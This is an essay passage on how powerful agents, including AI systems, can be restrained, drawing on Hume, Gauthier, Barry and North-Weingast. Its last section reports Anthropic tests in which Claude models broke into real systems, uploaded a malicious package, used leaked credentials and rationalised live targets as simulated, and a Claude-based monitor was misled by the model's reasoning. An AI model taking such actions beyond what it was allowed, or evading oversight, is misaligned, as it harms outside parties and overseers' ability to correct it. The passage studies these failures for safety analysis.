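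Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies nevertheless signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools could help governments detect a breach, but punishing one would still be up to the governments themselves, because no higher authority has power over the United States and China.

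In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. He outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading companies would have to assess the risks of their systems, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

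Within one country, evaluators would detect a breach of this plan and the government would punish it. The wait would also give slower institutions some time to react before a model started to speed up the development of its own replacement. But evaluators are limited by what they are allowed to see and publish. METR, for example, had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without much of its best evidence. Evaluators would need a legal right to the evidence and funding from someone other than the company.

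Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported the September call. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some force, because assessments and resident evaluators take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. The waiting period is harder to explain that way, because it would first delay whichever company is ahead. But its competitors would also have to wait when they reached the same point, so the leader might stay ahead. A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still restrain that company, so these arguments don't settle whether the rules would make people safer.

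The larger gap is that American law could not punish a foreign developer that ignored the wait. At the growth rate METR measured, such a developer could lengthen its models' time horizon by 46 per cent in 60 days and 77 per cent in 90. The US government could withhold chips, offer a treaty with inspections, or fall back on threatening sabotage.

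## Restraint that comes from the strong agent itself

Export controls, sabotage and waiting periods all depend on someone still being able to punish the leading agent for misbehaving. Once nobody can, only its own principles, promises or motives can restrain it.

### Hume's inferior creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a rational species living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice. The creatures would have to hand over whatever people wanted, so they could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

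This follows from Hume's view of justice, in which rules of property exist because they are useful to the society that keeps them, and lapse wherever they stop being useful, as in a shipwreck or a famine. An agent with nothing to fear from others gains nothing by following such rules towards them. Hobbes had based equality on each person's ability to kill any other, and Hume describes the case where some lack that ability.

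Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. He wrote that Europeans imagined American Indians were too, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity" in dealing with them. So in his own example, the strong did not give the weak even the gentle treatment he expected.

His remaining case is more hopeful. He wrote that men acting together were strong enough in every country to keep women from owning anything, but that women could usually win over individual men and so break up the alliance. This depends on the strong being many and having attachments of their own, whereas a single strong agent has no alliance to break up.

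### Morality as mutual advantage

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational agents have reason to be moral even if they don't care about one another. Farrelly's reader *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004) reprints his outline of the argument and a reply by Allen Buchanan.

Gauthier starts from a perfectly competitive market, in which everyone benefits when each person pursues their own interest, so nobody needs morality. In other situations, such as the prisoner's dilemma, everyone would gain if everyone accepted some limits on pursuing their own interest. Rational people would therefore bargain over those limits, and nobody could bargain with what they had already taken from the others by force.

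The hard part is explaining why anyone would keep the bargain. Gauthier compares a straightforward maximiser, who always takes the best payoff available, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people likely to do the same. The constrained maximiser sometimes gets cheated but also gets into deals that straightforward maximisers miss.

In Hobbes's dilemma, agents get 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for fighting, 3 for cheating a cooperator and 0 for being cheated. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise one another and cooperate in 80 per cent of their meetings. The other half are straightforward maximisers, who fool and cheat constrained ones in 20 per cent of their meetings. All other meetings end in a fight. Constrained maximisers then average 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2, so an agent does better by being trustworthy.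 But an agent that could fool constrained maximisers 80 per cent of the time would average 1.8. Gauthier's argument therefore works least well for an agent that is very good at deceiving others.

Gauthier accepts that restraint based on mutual benefit gives no protection to those who can neither help nor harm the strong. He writes that only agents whose abilities are roughly equal or complementary can expect cooperation to benefit them all. People, for example, benefit from horses without cooperating with them. Where one party would gain most by coercing another, it "would have no reason to refrain". The rule against bargaining with stolen goods does not help the weak here, because it applies only among agents who hope to make a deal.

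### Duties that do not depend on power

In his 1990 reply, Buchanan calls such theories "justice as reciprocity" because they give rights only to those who can benefit others or, in Hume's version, harm them. On Gauthier's version, a person born too severely disabled ever to contribute has no right to even minimal support from a rich society, and using that person in pain experiments would violate no rights. Buchanan contrasts this with subject-centred justice, which bases rights on features of individuals, such as their needs, rather than on their ability to benefit or harm others.

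He also points out that whether people can contribute depends on how a society organises its work. Dyslexia combined with a mild intellectual disability may shut someone out of a highly literate economy but hardly matter among hunter-gatherers. Whoever designs the economy therefore helps decide who counts as useful, and a theory that gives rights only to the useful provides no basis for judging whether the design was fair. An economy rebuilt around AI could leave most people unable to contribute even if their abilities stayed the same.

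The philosopher Brian Barry objected that a much stronger side can dominate instead of cooperating, so a theory of mutual advantage ends up approving rules that seem deeply unjust. *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister, 2010) traces this debate. Barry proposed impartiality instead, which means asking whether a rule would be acceptable from every position, including the weakest. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his *Theories of Justice* (1989), he sees no reason in principle to exclude animals from this test, since philosophers already include infants, who cannot bargain either.

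Martha Nussbaum went further in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), with a theory that starts from what each creature needs to live with dignity. John Rawls had tied justice to a capacity for a sense of justice rather than to strength, and Lister reports her objection that even this seems to exclude people with serious mental impairments. Rawls's defenders answer that he thought the capacity was sufficient for being owed justice, but never said it was necessary. Lister would make only the duty to share wealth fairly depend on reciprocity, and would excuse those who are unable to reciprocate. He holds that the duties not to kill or torture, and to rescue someone when this takes little sacrifice, apply whatever the other party would do.

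Such duties could protect the weak even if a strong agent cared only a little about them. Barry observes that giving animals' interests almost any weight would be enough to condemn much of what people do to them. Likewise, if taking something would benefit an agent by 1 and harm people by 100, the agent would hold back as long as it gave their loss more than a hundredth of the weight it gave its own gain.

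But a strong agent can have a reason to be just without being motivated to act on it. Barry rejects Hume's account as a theory of justice, yet finds it impressive as an explanation of when people show restraint. It explains why victors enslaved the defeated, why settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, and why people treat animals as they do. He adds that people seem never to run out of justifications for cruelty. Most of the suffering that modern societies inflict on animals involves no malice, because it is a by-product of the pursuit of profit or scientific publication. Arguments sometimes change behaviour. Barry knew several philosophers who became vegetarians after reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, but he thought very few books had this kind of effect.

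### What makes a ruler's promise credible

A strong agent might also promise to restrain itself. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, ask how a king who could refuse to repay his subjects persuades them to lend him money. He can build a reputation for repaying, or he can accept rules that prevent him from cheating. They argue that reputation alone has seldom been enough.

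A ruler's self-restraint may fail once he can replace the people he has been treating well. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

War can also weaken a ruler's restraint by making him less likely to survive to benefit from it. Suppose a king owes 100, and a good reputation gets him future loans worth 10 a year to him. With a discount factor of 0.95, those loans are worth 190 today, so he repays. If a war cuts his chance of surviving each year to one half, his discount factor falls to 0.475 and the loans are worth about 9, so he defaults. An encompassing interest in his subjects' future output would weaken in the same way.

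The Stuart kings of England used threats to obtain loans and repaid them when it suited them. In 1604–5 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and at the end of 1609 it still owed more than £20,000 of that sum. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented people with money to lend. Within nine years, government borrowing had grown more than tenfold. According to North and Weingast, the Crown's new promises were credible partly because Parliament had shown it could remove a king.

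Later economists disputed the evidence. North and Weingast pointed to the interest on government bonds, which fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1739, according to the LessWrong essay *1689 Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created*. But England was at war in 1693, so the starting rate was unusually high. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high or even rose in the decades after 1688. Interest rates moved with wars and political instability during much of the eighteenth century. In 1996 Gregory Clark found no significant effect on the return to capital in general, as Sussman notes in *Financial Developments in London*.

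Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, argues more narrowly that the Stuarts' main problem was that nobody trusted them to respect Parliament's rights, and that private property was less of an issue. Parliament addressed this by granting taxes for short periods. It gave William III the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, then for a year. Cox calculates the value of the revenue that Parliament could cut off, discounted for the time the king could go on collecting it. This value was about 7 per cent of the Crown's annual income under James II and about 69 per cent under William and Mary.

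Parliament also banned any standing army it had not approved. A king who meant to crush Parliament by force would have to break the law early, giving his opponents time to organise. Parliament was far more willing to fund a king it could punish, so by 1700 tax receipts had reached three times their average for 1665–85.

The dispute over interest rates is about how much the settlement reassured lenders. It doesn't affect the point on which North and Weingast agree with Cox, that the king's promises bound him because other people could punish him for breaking them. Without that threat, he could have changed any rule he set for himself.

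An agent with no one to fear could still bind itself by permanently giving away power, like the coalition member who hands a unit of strength to a weaker ally. But once it has given away enough that the others can hold it to its word, it is no longer far stronger than the rest. If it gives away less, its promise lasts only as long as it wants to keep it.

### Alignment as a substitute for outside constraint

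AI alignment is the attempt to build systems that pursue the aims their developers and users intend. If it succeeded completely, a system would treat people well without having to fear or need them. Hume argued that in the ideal case, where everyone cared about others' interests as much as their own, nobody would have thought of property or promises. He added that close families already come near to this.

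Even a kind superintelligence would leave people in the position of Hume's creatures, who keep what they have only as long as the stronger party allows it. People might live very well this way, but they would have no other protection if the superintelligence stopped being kind.

How much harm a failure does depends on whether anyone can correct it. Suppose a system's motives have a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and people can stop and repair 19 out of 20 failures. The chance of an irreparable failure within a century is then about 5 per cent. If people can't repair any failures, it is about 63 per cent, even though the motives are just as good. Developers also learn from the failures they survive, so if they can no longer correct a system, they lose the main way to improve its motives.

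As with any strong agent, an AI system's good behaviour under constraint does not show how it would behave unconstrained, and once the constraint is gone it may be too late to correct the system. Developers can try to test this earlier by staging situations in which the system seems free to misbehave, but a capable system may recognise the test and behave better during it.

### AI models that broke into real systems

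In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models, while being tested, did real harm outside the tests. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

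Anthropic doubts that this was an honest mistake. When it showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this of only 1 per cent. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. Only telling the model outright that the system was on the live internet stopped the upload, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do it in 22 per cent of replays.

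Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. The bias looks much like the habit Barry saw in people of inventing justifications, though nothing in these cases suggests cruelty. The models were pursuing an assigned task and gave too little weight to anyone in the way.

The other cases were mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised that it had reached a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of replays. When given explicit permission to abandon the task, the same model did so in every replay that started when its original target went offline.

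Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to hide their actions. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. These incidents are therefore poor evidence that current models seek power, but they suggest that a model's concern for outsiders can weaken when a task is difficult and the model has a convenient excuse.

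Newer models did better but still often caused harm. In a staged version of the test, Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. These rates probably overstate the danger, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also caused harm only after correctly concluding that the situation was fake.

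Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it found that Mythos 5 would probably have behaved better if it had kept some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a job. Anthropic had left these tasks out partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them much more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. Pressure to build useful products can therefore weaken alignment even at a company that is trying to achieve it.

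One result also counts against relying on AI to monitor AI. A monitor built on another Claude model flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. It flagged about half of them when the reasoning was removed.

The assessment is a company's account of its own products, though Anthropic has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. The assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access.

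The limits on the harm from the malicious package came from outside the model. PyPI removed the package within an hour, the session ran out of time while the model was preparing another, and Anthropic could change how it trained the next version. Anthropic calls robustly aligning extremely powerful future models "an unsolved technical challenge".
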